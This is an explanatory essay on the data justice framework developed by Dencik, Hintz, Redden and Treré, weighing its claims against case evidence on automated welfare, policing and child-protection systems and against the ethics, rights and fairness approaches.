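# Data justice: the framework of Joanna Redden, Lina Dencik, Arne Hintz and Emiliano Treré

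## What data justice means and how the idea arose

Data justice is a way of studying how the mass collection and use of data affects a society. Researchers who take this approach start from inequality and power, asking which groups are watched, scored and turned away by companies and governments, and how that relates to disadvantages those groups already had. Lina Dencik, Arne Hintz, Joanna Redden and Emiliano Treré, media scholars who worked together at Cardiff University in Wales, developed one version of it in a 2019 article and a 2022 book. Other scholars use the term for rather different projects.

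### Basic terms

Datafication turns behaviour and social relations into data that someone can analyse and act on. For example, a shopper who scans a loyalty card gets a discount and leaves a record of what the household eats and when money runs short. The definition in Western University's *Joanna Redden awarded Dorothy Killam Fellowship for AI research* (2026) also includes the purpose, which is that such data can inform decisions.

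Organisations often use software to make decisions about people or to help staff make them. Such software is called an automated decision system, and it often works by scoring. The most familiar example is the credit score that a bank checks before granting a loan. In *Data justice*, a 2025 chapter written for criminologists, Redden adds examples from hiring, housing, policing, sentencing and child welfare, where scoring systems have falsely flagged people as high risk.

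Social justice concerns how a society's institutions share out money, respect and political voice, and whether some groups keep getting less than others. Disadvantage that ordinary institutions produce by working as they normally do is usually called structural injustice. For example, if a town closes its benefits office and moves all claims to a website, claimants without a computer miss payments they are entitled to, even though no official wanted that.

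### The authors and the Data Justice Lab

Dencik, Hintz and Redden launched the Data Justice Lab, a research group in Cardiff University's school of journalism and media, in March 2017. Treré later joined them as a director. In the university's *Data Justice Lab launched* (2017), Dencik explained the lab's purpose by saying that the way institutions profile and sort people may cause whole communities to lose access to services or be wrongly targeted.

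Much of the group's background was in research on media and protest, according to the contributor notes in the 2019 article by Dencik, Hintz and colleagues. Dencik had published on digital media and resistance, Hintz on media activism and digital policy, and Treré on protest movements. Redden had written *The Mediation of Poverty* (2014) and was publishing on data harms, meaning damage to people or groups caused by how others collect, analyse or use data about them.

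Redden has since moved to Western University in Canada, where much of her research is on government use of AI. The Canadian federal government has documented more than 400 AI applications, and Redden told Western University that the public still has too little information about how such systems work and what effects they have. Her faculty's news service, FIMS News, reports in *Joanna Redden awarded a 2026 Dorothy Killam Fellowship* that she wants the public to have a say in whether, where and how government uses AI, and hopes to help by providing better evidence of its effects. Dencik has moved to Goldsmiths in London and has written much of the later theory without Redden, so a claim by one is not necessarily shared by the other.

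### After Snowden

The idea is older than the Lab. In June 2013 newspapers began to publish documents that Edward Snowden, a former contractor, had leaked from the US National Security Agency, showing that the agency and its British counterpart, GCHQ, were collecting data from communication networks in bulk. In the debate that followed, one side stressed security and efficiency and the other stressed privacy. In *Data justice*, an essay that shares its title with the book, Dencik and Sanchez-Monedero (2022) object to this framing. They think the burden of surveillance falls mostly on people who are already poor or marginalised, which is easy to miss when the problem is described as the state watching everybody.

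Opponents of surveillance worked mainly with technology and law. They taught people to use encryption at "crypto-parties", lobbied over the Investigatory Powers Bill, and took GCHQ to a tribunal, which found some of the agency's activities unlawful. *Towards data justice?* (Dencik, Hintz and Cable, 2016) asked whether these efforts had reached people who campaign on other issues.

Between March and June 2015 they interviewed eleven activists in the UK, for about an hour each. The interviewees came from Greenpeace, the Trades Union Congress, the Stop the War Coalition, the Muslim Council of Wales and the housing group ACORN, among others. None specialised in digital rights or ran their organisation's technology.

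Many of these activists had experience of undercover police in their own groups or knew someone who had, and most found only the scale of the leaks surprising. Hardly any of them changed their practices. Greenpeace overhauled its communications as a direct result of the leaks, and CAGE, which campaigns for victims of the "war on terror", did so after its interview. Most of the others didn't use encryption. Some said they lacked the skill or the time, while others felt that secrecy would contradict their identity as open and legal mass movements with nothing to hide. Some relied on data collection themselves. ACORN, for example, organised with NationBuilder, a program that pulls social media profiles into a campaign's own database.

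Most of the activists also did not regard surveillance as their issue. They sympathised with the digital rights groups and left the matter to them. "I don't think it's for us to campaign on surveillance," an anti-fracking activist told the researchers. The researchers saw such answers as a sign of a "disconnect" between people who work on technology and people who work on social justice.

Eleven interviews, arranged mostly through existing contacts, cannot show how common that attitude was among British activists or whether it was a mistake. Campaigns have limited time and money, as the researchers concede, and a housing group that leaves surveillance law to specialists may be dividing the work sensibly. The case for a new concept needs a further premise, which Dencik and colleagues take from the surveillance scholars Mark Andrejevic and David Lyon. They hold that bulk data collection is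 a way to find patterns and sort populations into groups, which states and companies share an interest in doing. If that is right, ACORN's members have a stake in data collection even if nobody ever reads ACORN's emails, because the sorting can affect who gets a flat or a job. The researchers admit that such effects are hard to establish in concrete terms, so in 2016 the premise was closer to a hypothesis than a finding.

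They called the work of following it up "data justice". The term covered the effects of data-driven processes on "substantive social and economic justice claims", including both surveillance that deters protest and the less visible use of data to govern people. An American consumer group focused on economic exploitation had already called itself Data Justice in 2015. In a later book chapter, *Towards Data Justice*, Dencik, Hintz and Cable used the same eleven interviews but widened the subject, so a section on resistance to surveillance became one on resistance to datafication.

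### The 2019 article

In May 2018 the Lab hosted a two-day conference on data justice at Cardiff. More than 200 people came, including lawyers, geographers, computer scientists and campaigners. In *Exploring data justice*, Dencik, Hintz and colleagues (2019) introduced eight of the papers in a special issue of the journal *Information, Communication & Society*. They report that scholars use "data justice" for analysis that "pays particular attention to structural inequality" and shows how unevenly data affects different groups. Dencik and Sanchez-Monedero later quoted this passage to explain the concept. It is an odd definition because it describes how other scholars were using the term and leaves room for several theories of why the unevenness matters.

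The four authors also wanted to move beyond a debate they found too centred on the United States. They did not dismiss that debate, since American companies dominate the digital economy, but they thought Europe differed enough to need its own account of the problems and remedies. They pointed as well to the rapid growth of data collection in Asia and Africa, and to Latin America's own history of working with data. They also objected that researchers overlook ways of understanding data that come from outside the mainstream.

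For one of the eight papers, Silvia Masiero and Soumyo Das interviewed people in India who depend on the Public Distribution System, which provides subsidised goods to the poor. The government was then building Aadhaar, its biometric population database, into its anti-poverty programmes. They identified legal, design-related and informational injustices that had not existed before datafication. Someone who took a narrower view and asked only about security and privacy would miss much of this.

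### Critique or ideal

In their 2019 article, Dencik and colleagues leave open whether "just data" is something to aim for at all. They first give the case against. Data is central to contemporary capitalism and its inequalities of power, so under present conditions "data justice" can look like an oxymoron. Making it a goal might then do harm by legitimizing structures that people have to overturn before they can begin to say what just data would be. On this view, the term is useful as a form of critique, a way to bring older struggles against inequality and domination into arguments about technology without promising an end state.

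Others, the authors write, keep the ideal because it helps with reform. They start from existing conditions and use the ideal to identify where and how a data system has to change. Some groups were already doing something like this. The Detroit Digital Justice Coalition worked with residents to identify the harms that could follow when public bodies collect data about them, then drew up guidelines for more equitable collection and use.

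The two views can lead to different demands. If a council scored families for the risk of child neglect, a reformer would ask for better data and a right of appeal. A critic would ask why the council rations social work by score at all, and would worry that a right of appeal makes the scoring look respectable, but would have no ready answer for a family that needs to appeal next week.

The oxymoron argument also fits poorly with some of the papers it introduces. Dorothy Kidd describes how Indigenous groups have made their own maps since the 1970s to contest control of their land, though she adds that the maps were effective only alongside long-term political organising. Another paper covers the Environmental Data & Governance Initiative, whose members archived vulnerable scientific data after the 2016 US election. These groups used data against powerful interests under existing capitalism.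 The argument is therefore more plausible for large commercial and state systems than for data in general, and even for those systems the authors leave open whether anyone can redirect the infrastructure.

They still lean towards critique, writing "we should" of the first position and attributing the second to "others". In a 2020 interview with INEQ, an inequality research initiative at the University of Helsinki, Dencik said that the Lab's researchers were trying to use the term "more as a critique". Redden made a milder statement in 2025, rejecting a predefined end goal and any universal ideal but not repeating that the idea of just data may be a contradiction. Redden closed by asking how things could be otherwise "to enable flourishing for everyone".

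### Fraser's what, who and how

Critics and reformers both need an account of justice, and Dencik in particular has drawn on the philosopher Nancy Fraser for one. In *Abnormal Justice* (2008), Fraser argued that people who disagree about justice can no longer count on sharing background assumptions. For decades after the Second World War, most took justice to mean a fair division of economic goods among the citizens of one state. Without that agreement, three more basic questions are open to dispute. The "what" is the substance of justice, which might be economic shares, a group's standing in other people's eyes, or political voice. The "who" is the circle of people whose interests count. The "how" is the procedure for settling disputes about the other two.

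Fraser gives the example of a trade dispute in which a US company tells an arbitration panel that Canada's labour and environmental laws illegally restrain trade. The parties disagree about whether the injustice is economic or an attack on democratic self-government, and about whether to consider only Canadians or also workers in poorer countries. Activists outside deny that a treaty panel should decide the case at all.

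In 2018 Dencik, Jansen and Metcalfe asked the same questions about datafication. Suppose the council that scores families bought its software from a foreign company, and the score depends heavily on postcode and on whether a family receives benefits. Redden reports that investigators found heavy weights on variables like these in real policing and child welfare systems, where they can stand in for ethnicity or poverty. A mother whom the system wrongly flags could complain that the council used data that belongs to her. She could complain that the score treats poverty as a sign of bad parenting, an insult that owning her data would not repair. Or she could complain that nobody consulted families like hers before the purchase. These are different answers to the "what". Dencik, Jansen and Metcalfe doubt that ownership is a sufficient answer, because data arises from social relations and is used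 largely for sorting and prediction.

The question of "who" is no easier to settle. Her score is based on a comparison with many other families' records, so those families may also have a claim, as may neighbours who share her postcode. The software's designers live in another country and are not accountable to the voters who elected the council.

As for the "how", she might go to a court or a data protection authority, or engineers might offer to check whether the system makes errors at equal rates across groups. Each route suits a different version of the complaint, and no one has the agreed authority to choose between them. A judge may also be unable to find out how the system produced the score, since sometimes even its designers don't know.

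Fraser saw some good in this kind of confusion, because people can raise injustices that the old assumptions hid. But it also makes redress harder, because redress requires a fairly stable framework for judging claims and institutions with the power to act on those judgments.

The instability predates datafication. Fraser suspected that settled agreement about justice was the historical exception, and Dencik and colleagues accept this, describing datafication as an extension of older injustices. Following the political theorist Iris Marion Young, who held that a sense of justice begins with listening, they approach the three questions through the experience of particular groups rather than in the abstract. These groups are low-waged workers, refugees and asylum seekers, and minorities whom the police target.

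## The argument of the 2022 book and the evidence behind it

The eight chapters of *Data Justice* (2022) each have one named author. Dencik wrote the first and last, Redden the second and fourth, Treré the third and seventh, and Hintz the fifth and sixth. But the chapters build on one another, and Dafne Calvo (2023) reads the book as a single theory in a review for *Revista de Comunicación*.

### From capitalism to social justice

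Dencik starts with the economy. She argues that technology companies use their monopolies to accumulate data and then profit from it, under a regime she calls "infrastructural dependence". In *The 'golden view'*, Dencik, Redden and colleagues (2019) describe something similar on a small scale in Britain, where a few companies, such as Xantura and CallCredit, sell risk assessments to many councils. A council that never builds its own expertise can become locked in to its supplier.

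Redden extends the analysis of market logic to government. Under what she calls "neoliberal governance", citizens have to protect themselves individually from tracking and data extraction. Treré then questions the idea that data works the same way everywhere. He wants researchers to draw on traditions outside the West, though he regards all knowledge as a product of mixing and doesn't propose replacing one canon with another.

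In her chapter on data harms, Redden applies the theory to cases and argues that the practices that hurt minorities are part of how political systems normally run. Hintz describes a "citizen-consumer" who can choose from many digital services but has very little say in their design. He finds the same individualism in legislation, which makes no provision for people to manage data together, and he wants citizens to ask whether an organisation needs to collect the data at all. Treré's chapter on movements covers a wide range of groups that see data justice as a precondition for social justice. Dencik closes by adding that how companies and governments justify datafication matters as well as its effects, and that a campaign for data justice need not involve advanced technology.

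The economic chapters help explain why data systems spread. They can't show that the systems make inequality worse, since a monopolist could sell a tool that treats poor families better than officials did. For that claim, the book relies on Redden's chapters and the Lab's field research.

Redden's 2025 chapter, which condenses the book's introduction, gives the current version of the claim. She writes that datafication entrenches and speeds up existing injustice and creates new relations of power. Because she rejects a fixed end goal, her approach has no threshold above which a system counts as just. The remaining questions are what a given system does to particular people and whether they would be better off without it.

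### Deserving and undeserving

States have long used categories to decide who gets help, and one of the oldest separates the deserving poor from the undeserving. Redden argues that automation builds such categories into infrastructure and code. Agencies hold the most data about people who already use their services, developers turn those records into variables and thresholds, and staff see a score but not the judgments that went into it. She places this in a longer history of states using tools such as the map and the census to survey and regulate people.

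Her main example is robo-debt, an Australian debt-recovery system. In 2016 the Department of Human Services began to estimate welfare recipients' earnings by averaging their income over the year. A woman might have no work for six months, claim benefits, and then earn 30,000 dollars in the next six. Averaging her income over 26 fortnights makes it seem that she earned about 1,150 dollars in each, including those for which she correctly reported no earnings. The system would therefore calculate that she owed money.

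Until 2016, an official had to investigate such a case before the department sent a debt notice. Redden (2018) explains in *The Harm That Data Do* that the new system dropped this step and recipients had to prove they owed nothing, sometimes with pay slips from seven years earlier. The number of notices reportedly rose from 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week. One social service organisation found that a quarter of the notices it investigated were wrong.

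The averaging was a crude shortcut that involved no judgement about who deserves help. Redden's explanation is about the officials' willingness to use it on people with little time or money to object. That is plausible, but a department that only wanted to save on staff might have done the same. The case is much stronger evidence of the harm than of the motive.

In Arkansas, an algorithm replaced nurses in deciding how many hours of home care a disabled person should get. Nurses instead helped people fill in a questionnaire and entered the answers. Seven people sued with the help of Legal Aid of Arkansas, six of whom had lost more than 30 percent of their weekly hours. State officials defended the system as fair and objective. In 2018 a judge ordered the department running the system to stop using it, and held the department in contempt when it refused. Redden argues from such cases that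 when software replaces human discretion, the people affected lose a chance to correct mistakes.

### Kinds of data harm

The Lab keeps a running list of such cases, the *Data Harm Record* (Redden, Brand and Terzieva, 2020). It compiles harms from the use of algorithmic systems, drawn from earlier reporting and research, to help people learn from them and prevent more. Redden sorted a condensed version into six kinds of harm in *Six ways and counting that big data systems are harming society*, published in The Conversation.

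The first kind of harm is targeting people for their vulnerability, as when data brokers sold lists of rape victims and people with addictions. The second is misuse of personal information. American Express, for example, lowered a man's credit rating because other people who shopped where he did had poor repayment records. The third is discrimination, as when car insurers charged more in minority neighbourhoods than in white ones with the same risk. The remaining kinds are data breaches, political manipulation, and errors in data or systems, including watch-lists that wrongly named people and in some cases led to their detention or deportation.

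Redden has since changed the list. In a video about the book, quoted in Rights for Children's *Data dangers*, she lists data uses that exploit, discriminate, invade privacy, surveil, injure, manipulate and exclude. She adds that these uses harm communities and whole societies as well as individuals.

Only some of the Record bears on the claim that data systems entrench disadvantage. A breach at Ashley Madison, a website for people seeking affairs, exposed rich and poor customers alike. The Record also lists only failures, so it cannot show how often systems fail or whether the officials they replaced failed more often.

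### Scoring in British councils

The Lab tried to map the use of scoring and similar analytics across British public services. When Hintz (2018) announced the project, *Data Scores as Governance*, he described its report as the first comprehensive overview of the subject. The researchers sent 423 freedom of information requests to local authorities and their partner agencies, and had received 328 replies when they published the 2019 article. They identified 53 councils using predictive analytics. They studied six systems closely and interviewed 17 public sector workers and 10 people from civil society groups.

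The figure of 53 needs careful interpretation because councils had no shared definition of data analytics. Bournemouth's entries include Scoot and Mova, which control traffic lights, and several councils listed general-purpose software for making charts. But nineteen councils on the list used "risk based verification", which determines how thoroughly staff check a person's benefit claim.

Some of the systems went much further. Bristol combined 35 data sets, including data on school attendance, domestic abuse and mental health, and gave every child in the area a score for how likely they were to become a victim of exploitation. In Hackney, Xantura's software sent identifiable data to case workers once a family passed a risk threshold. Manchester asked people for consent to hold their data, but Hackney did not, on the grounds that asking would make its system less effective.

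Public sector workers told Dencik, Redden and colleagues that they needed the systems to cope with austerity. Central government had cut funding for English local authorities by up to 60 percent since 2010. Some workers were also thinking of child deaths such as Baby P's, where agencies had failed to share what they knew. The civil society groups worried more about stigma. A member of Netpol, which monitors the police, pointed out that most people never come across these systems and only a "risk population" does.

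People could not find out their own score, or how the software had produced it, in any of the six cases. Staff often could not say what action had followed from the scores, and councils said they lacked the money for a full evaluation. As a result, the councils had little evidence that scoring helped families, and the researchers had little evidence of how it affected them. In the project's report, the researchers also warned that such systems can measure how school absences affect a child but leave out the effects of school cuts.

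### Why governments drop systems

Redden, Brand and colleagues (2022), in *Automating Public Services*, looked for systems that governments had paused or cancelled. They asked experts in several countries for examples and searched news stories, government documents and websites, mostly in 2020. They found 61 systems, of which 33 were in North America, 10 in the UK, 11 in the rest of Europe and 7 in Australia and New Zealand. They then wrote 12 case studies on child welfare, fraud detection and policing, and interviewed 23 people.

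A system could have several reasons against its name:

| Factor in the decision | Systems (of 61) |
|---|---|
| Agency's doubts about effectiveness | 31 |
| Civil society criticism or protest | 26 |
| Critical media investigation | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| Government concern about privacy, fairness, bias or discrimination | 13 |
| Critical government review | 12 |
| Political intervention | 8 |
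| Procurement or ownership | 6 |
| Company withdrew the system | 3 |
| Other | 5 |

The most common reason was that the agency doubted whether the system worked. Governments' own concerns about privacy, bias and discrimination figured in 13 cases. Protesters and litigants often raised discrimination too, so that count does not show how many systems discriminated. Still, half of this evidence is mainly about whether systems were useful, and a system can be useless without being unjust.

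Searching news stories for cancellations turns up the ones that journalists wrote about, so it isn't surprising that critical coverage appears so often. Redden and colleagues acknowledge that their list may be incomplete and that patterns are hard to establish without public registers. Of the 61 cases, 18 were pre-emptive bans or moratoriums, mostly on facial recognition, although some of the police forces involved may have tried the technology earlier.

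The 31 systems that agencies used and then cancelled are more informative about harm. Michigan's automated fraud system ran from 2013 to 2015 and, like robo-debt, wrongly accused thousands of people. Some went bankrupt or saw their families break up. Both systems continued for years after reviews and press reports had made the damage clear, which supports the researchers' complaint that stopping a running system takes a great deal of work.

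Their best argument about inequality is that errors accumulate for people who rely on many public services, because they pass through many automated systems. Suppose each system wrongly flags 2 percent of the people it processes in every group. Someone who goes through five systems has nearly a 10 percent chance of at least one false flag, if the errors are independent. Errors would then fall mostly on poorer people even if every system passed a test for bias. But officials make mistakes too, and someone who deals with five offices could receive just as many wrong decisions from staff working without software.

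In *Governments' use of automated decision-making systems reflects systemic issues of injustice*, Redden writes that the findings show that automated systems "can lead to greater inequality". The cases support this claim about what can happen. In the 2025 chapter, Redden makes the stronger claim that the spread of data collection and use is entrenching injustice, and supporting that takes more than a list of cases.

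### The Los Angeles police

One case study covers two systems that the Los Angeles Police Department used. PredPol forecast where crime was likely to happen, and Laser singled out people and places for police attention. Critics of such software worry about a feedback loop. If police record many minor offences in a poor neighbourhood, the software sends more officers there, they record more minor offences, and the next forecast looks even more justified.

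The department announced in April 2020 that it would stop using PredPol. According to Redden, the police attributed the end of both systems to financial constraints linked to Covid-19. The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, which had investigated and fought the systems for years, saw the decisions as a response to community organising. The coalition was particularly concerned about the treatment of homeless people. The department's Office of the Inspector General had found weak oversight and inconsistency, and had raised concerns about racial profiling. A civilian oversight panel had also questioned whether the systems were effective.

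The pandemic can't be the whole explanation, because Redden and colleagues date the end of Laser to 2018. For PredPol, the two accounts could both be true, since a department that has to save money will more readily give up a program that its own overseers have criticised. Neither account shows whether PredPol led to more police contact with Black, Latino or homeless residents than there would have been if commanders had planned the patrols themselves.

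### Comparisons with unaided officials

Researchers have made that kind of comparison for child protection. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, introduced its Family Screening Tool in August 2016. When someone reports possible neglect, the tool uses county records to predict how likely the authorities are to eventually remove the child from home, and shows the screener a score from 1 to 20. The software recommends an investigation by default for the highest scores, but a supervisor can override the recommendation.

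Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, used data from 2010 to 2020 to compare reports from before and after the tool was introduced. Before the tool, staff were 11 percentage points more likely to investigate a report if it involved a Black child. The gap was still about 9 to 10 points among children with the same potential for future maltreatment, so differences in risk did not explain all of it. With the tool, the overall gap in investigations shrank by 3.3 points, and the gap in removals from home within three months shrank by about 1.7 points, or 48 percent.

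This is the opposite of what one would expect from a general claim about entrenchment. The result is not from a randomised trial, though, and it assumes that the trends for Black and White children would otherwise have stayed parallel, which is consistent with the earlier trends. For removals, the researchers also got a similar result using a comparison group of reports that state law requires the county to investigate whatever the score. Allegheny County's *Evaluation Findings on the Use of Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* gives a larger figure, a 73 percent cut in the removal gap, but only among reports that staff had already chosen to investigate.

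Rittenhouse and colleagues also found fewer false alarms and fewer missed cases for both groups. That finding is weaker because they used later removals to identify errors, and officials' and courts' decisions to remove children may be biased. A gap can also close because more White families are investigated, which a critic of surveillance would be unlikely to welcome. Vaithianathan and Putnam-Hornstein helped build the tool, so they have a stake in the results.

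Outside evaluators had examined the tool earlier. Allegheny County's *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) acknowledges that their methods were less robust than a randomised trial. The full *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (2019) adds that there was probably too little data to detect changes in how consistently screeners treated children within each racial group.

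Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together*, ran a randomised trial in a Colorado county with a sample of 4,681. Teams of social workers could consult a similar score for some families and had only their usual information for the rest. They were free to ignore the score. Grimon and Mills measured harm with hospital records rather than the agency's own decisions.

Children in the group with the tool, which Vaithianathan's team also built, had 21 percent fewer hospital admissions for injuries, while the overall rate of investigation stayed the same. Gaps in harm by race, ethnicity, gender and income roughly halved, but those estimates were not statistically significant. Workers with the tool investigated Black children with low scores less often, and Grimon and Mills could not detect any resulting rise in harm. Black children made up only 4 percent of the sample, so this result is tentative.

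The workers didn't simply follow the score, and notes from their meetings suggest that having it freed them to think about what had changed in a family. Grimon and Mills estimated that letting the algorithm decide alone would probably have produced worse results, with more investigation of Hispanic and low-income children. This fits Redden's objection to removing human discretion fairly well. The Colorado tool gave staff extra information to consult, while Robo-debt and the Arkansas system took a decision away from staff.

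So the claim that automated systems entrench inequality is too broad. The evidence better supports a narrower claim, that these systems are dangerous when they replace human judgment and leave poor people to prove that the system made a mistake. Even in child protection, the evidence on predictive tools is not all favourable. Some American research has found that they increased the surveillance of low-income families, and Rittenhouse and colleagues describe earlier comparisons of algorithms with human decision-makers as few and mixed.

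Black people make up 13.5 percent of Allegheny County's population, but more than half of the reports to its child protection system involve a Black child, and the tool is used only after someone has made a report. Rittenhouse and colleagues cite evidence that poverty is a cause of maltreatment. A researcher who starts from social justice might therefore want to compare the tool with direct payments to families, which neither study did.

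## Why social justice instead of ethics, fairness or individual rights

An auditor could check whether Allegheny County's screening tool makes as many mistakes about Black families as about White ones, but that wouldn't settle whether the county should score families at all. Data justice researchers start with questions like the second, while most other work on the harms of data starts from ethics, individual rights or algorithmic fairness.

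To compare these approaches, suppose a city pays benefits to 10,000 people and buys software that scores each of them for fraud. The claimants fall into two ethnic groups, and 95 percent of each group are honest. The software wrongly flags 10 percent of the honest claimants in each group. For simplicity, assume it also flags everyone who cheats.

| | Group A | Group B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimants | 4,000 | 6,000 | 10,000 |
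| Honest claimants | 3,800 | 5,700 | 9,500 |
| Honest claimants flagged | 380 | 570 | 950 |
| Dishonest claimants flagged | 200 | 300 | 500 |

The city investigates 1,450 people, and almost two-thirds of them have done nothing wrong. It doesn't score tax filers, although some of them cheat too.

### Data ethics

Data ethics consists of principles and procedures for handling data responsibly, which companies often adopt voluntarily. *Constructing Commercial Data Ethics* (Taylor and Dencik, 2020) examines how technology firms use data ethics, based on fieldwork from 2014 to 2019 and a small final round of interviews with campaigners, company staff and others in Europe.

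Some of the people they quote make a good case for ethics. Silkie Carlo, who directed the campaign group Big Brother Watch, thought a legal framework for AI would need ethical groundwork. Christiane Woopen, who chaired Germany's data ethics commission, asked what else a democracy could judge its rules by. An ethics committee can also embarrass the company that appoints it. Members of the committee at DeepMind Health, a Google subsidiary, signed no confidentiality agreements and could hire outside researchers. They publicly questioned whether the subsidiary could stop Google's parent company from using patient data for profit. The committee ended in 2018, the year Google absorbed the business.

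Taylor and Dencik found that most corporate ethics is what they call micro-ethics. A typical code requires individual employees to respect privacy, obtain consent and keep data secure, but does not challenge the company's business model. They use "macro-ethics" for questions about how a society should govern a technology and where it should set limits, and they found it mainly in universities.

Palantir, an American data analytics company, is their clearest example. It has a privacy and civil liberties team, and its ethics statement recommends building privacy into systems and keeping humans involved in decisions. But its critics mostly object to the work itself, such as its support for US immigration enforcement. When the researchers asked whether the team or outside advisers could veto a project, the team's co-director replied, "I wouldn't characterise it as an explicit veto." Facebook's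 ethics review of 2016–17 left out labour practices, though the company relied on low-paid workers in poorer countries to check posts for violence and sexual abuse.

Companies may also use ethical debate to delay regulation. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger sat on an expert group that advised the European Commission on AI and worked for months on "non-negotiable red lines". Metzinger told the European Parliament that industry members then insisted on taking those words out of the document.

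In the invented city, a code of this kind might lead the software company to encrypt the records and tell claimants about the score. Even if the company followed the code, 950 honest people would still face an investigation. The code would give its staff no reason to ask why the city wanted to score only benefit claimants.

This criticism applies to companies more than to ethics. A philosopher could object on ethical grounds to treating benefit claimants as suspects, and calling the city's policy unjust is already a moral claim. Taylor and Dencik seem to agree, since they end by asking for "a more expansive ethics of the digital" that aims for justice. Their examples also come largely from big firms that were already in trouble with the public, so they can't show how often a code quietly stops a bad project. It is harder to answer the objection that whoever appoints an ethics team can also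 dismiss it. Dencik (2025), in *'Rescuing' data justice?*, points to companies that removed their ethics teams when the teams got in the way of business.

### Individual rights

A company can't withdraw a legal right so easily. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, in force since 2018, gives people rights over the information that organisations hold about them, including the right to see it.

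Dencik objects that such rights centre on the individual, whereas data systems sort people into groups and affect whole populations. Taylor and Dencik describe a production line where software calculated workers' average speed at a task, and those who were slower than average lost their jobs. They report an interpretation under which the figures became personal data only when they affected the workers, which is late for legal protection to start.

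Human rights law is broader and includes the right to a fair trial and freedom of association. Dencik thinks it allows a fuller view of how a system affects people. But she writes that campaigners in Europe have often put privacy and free expression ahead of racism and poverty, and digital rights organisations have had more influence on policy than community groups.

A Dutch case is the best evidence for the rights approach. The government used a system called SyRI (*Systeem Risico Indicatie*) to look for fraud in benefits, allowances and taxes. According to the human rights site OpenGlobalRights, officials had run pilots for nearly a decade without a specific legal basis before Parliament passed the legislation in 2014 with no meaningful debate. Human Rights Watch (2020) reports that people had no way to know or challenge their risk scores, which the government could keep for up to two years.

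A court ruling ended SyRI in February 2020. According to The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), the legislation did not comply with Article 8 of the Convention, which protects private and family life. The government had carried out one data protection assessment when it introduced SyRI, but the judges thought each local project might need its own.

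A case based on an individual right therefore stopped a system that affected many people. The case was also less individual than its legal basis suggests, since five of the seven claimants listed in The Hague District Court's judgment were organisations. They included a human rights lawyers' committee and the National Clients' Council, which represents people who depend on benefits.

But the victory was limited. The court accepted that the state had a pressing need to detect fraud, and objected to the lack of transparency and the failure to balance this need fairly against people's privacy. In *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment*, Zuiderveen Borgesius and Van Bekkum (2021) consider the ruling important but think it reveals little about automated fraud detection in general, because the judges kept to the circumstances of the case. The government then proposed new legislation,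 which Appelman, Fahy and van Hoboken (2021) describe as arguably more invasive in *Social Welfare, Risk Profiling and Fundamental Rights*.

The 950 honest people in the invented city would gain a lot from rights like these. They could demand to see their scores and contest them, and a court might shut the system down if the city refused. But if the city published its method and offered a decent appeals process, a court might decide that it met privacy requirements and let it keep scoring only benefit claimants. A discrimination claim could challenge that choice more directly, though the claimants would have to persuade a judge that discrimination law covers poverty.

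Redden relies on rights too. The 2025 chapter mentions successful challenges in several countries, some under data protection law or the Convention and others over a lack of due process. The list of cancelled systems gives a reason to doubt that rights are enough, though not to abandon them, since most of the cancellations happened without a recorded legal challenge.

### Algorithmic fairness

Researchers in algorithmic fairness define fairness as a measurable property of a system's outputs, such as equal error rates across groups. Such measurements have produced some of the field's most persuasive evidence. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica examined COMPAS, software that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. They compared the scores of about 7,000 people with whether those people later reoffended. Among those who did not, the software had labelled Black defendants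 high risk almost twice as often as White defendants. Two years later, in *Gender Shades*, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru showed that commercial face analysis programs made far more mistakes about darker-skinned women than about lighter-skinned men.

Redden cites both audits as evidence of injustice. The case for data justice would be hard to make without them, because showing that a system harms some groups more than others requires measuring how it affects each group.

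Audits have also changed what organisations do. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) lists several examples, including Amazon scrapping a job-application screening program that was biased against women, and UK police altering a risk tool over concerns that it flagged too many people from poorer areas. Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who co-wrote a textbook on fairness, thinks none of this would have happened without public scrutiny or legal pressure.

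Hoffmann (2019), in *Where fairness fails*, argues that fairness research has inherited three weaknesses from American discrimination law. One comes from the courts' tendency to look for a particular wrongdoer who caused a particular harm. Fairness researchers can make a similar mistake by looking for bad data or a bad algorithm when the problem may lie in the institution that uses them.

Another weakness is considering one kind of disadvantage at a time. The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw found that Black women lost employment cases partly because judges compared them with Black men on race and with White women on sex. Checking more combinations of traits helps, but Hoffmann wants researchers to study how institutions create the ranking of social groups, including the advantages it gives to those at the top.

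Hoffmann also objects that both fields concentrate on rights, opportunities and money. Google once returned degrading results for the search "black girls", and neither payment nor a change to the software fully makes up for an insult like that.

Dencik and Sanchez-Monedero put the point about institutions more strongly. They see bias in data systems as a structural feature rather than a bug, and trace it to a long history of sorting people. Judging by the British police tool, this goes too far if it means that repairs are pointless. Hoffmann is more careful and does not consider the limits of fairness work "absolute or impossible to overcome".

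The invented city's software passes the usual tests. It has the same false-alarm rate for both groups, it flags 14.5 percent of each group, and about 34 percent of the people it flags in each are cheating. It can pass all these tests at once because both groups cheat at the same rate. If 10 percent of group B were cheating, the software would flag 540 honest people and 600 dishonest ones in that group. Its flags would then be right 53 percent of the time in group B but still only 34 percent in group A, even with equal error rates. Somebody would have to decide which kind of equality mattered, and researchers have argued over the same choice in the case of COMPAS.

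Two groups can also have equal error rates and still suffer unequal harm. Hoffmann points out that better-off people have more time and money to contest a wrong decision. Suppose half of the honest people flagged in group A can clear their names before the city stops their payments, but only a tenth of those in group B can. Then 190 people in group A (5 percent of its honest claimants) and 513 in group B (9 percent) lose money they are entitled to.

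### Measuring more

A fairness researcher could reply that these can be measured too. The same mathematics works if an audit counts lost payments instead of the software's flags. The researcher could also compare claimants with tax filers, which would show an inequality that the first audit missed, since an honest claimant has a 10 percent chance of a false accusation from the software and an honest tax filer has none.

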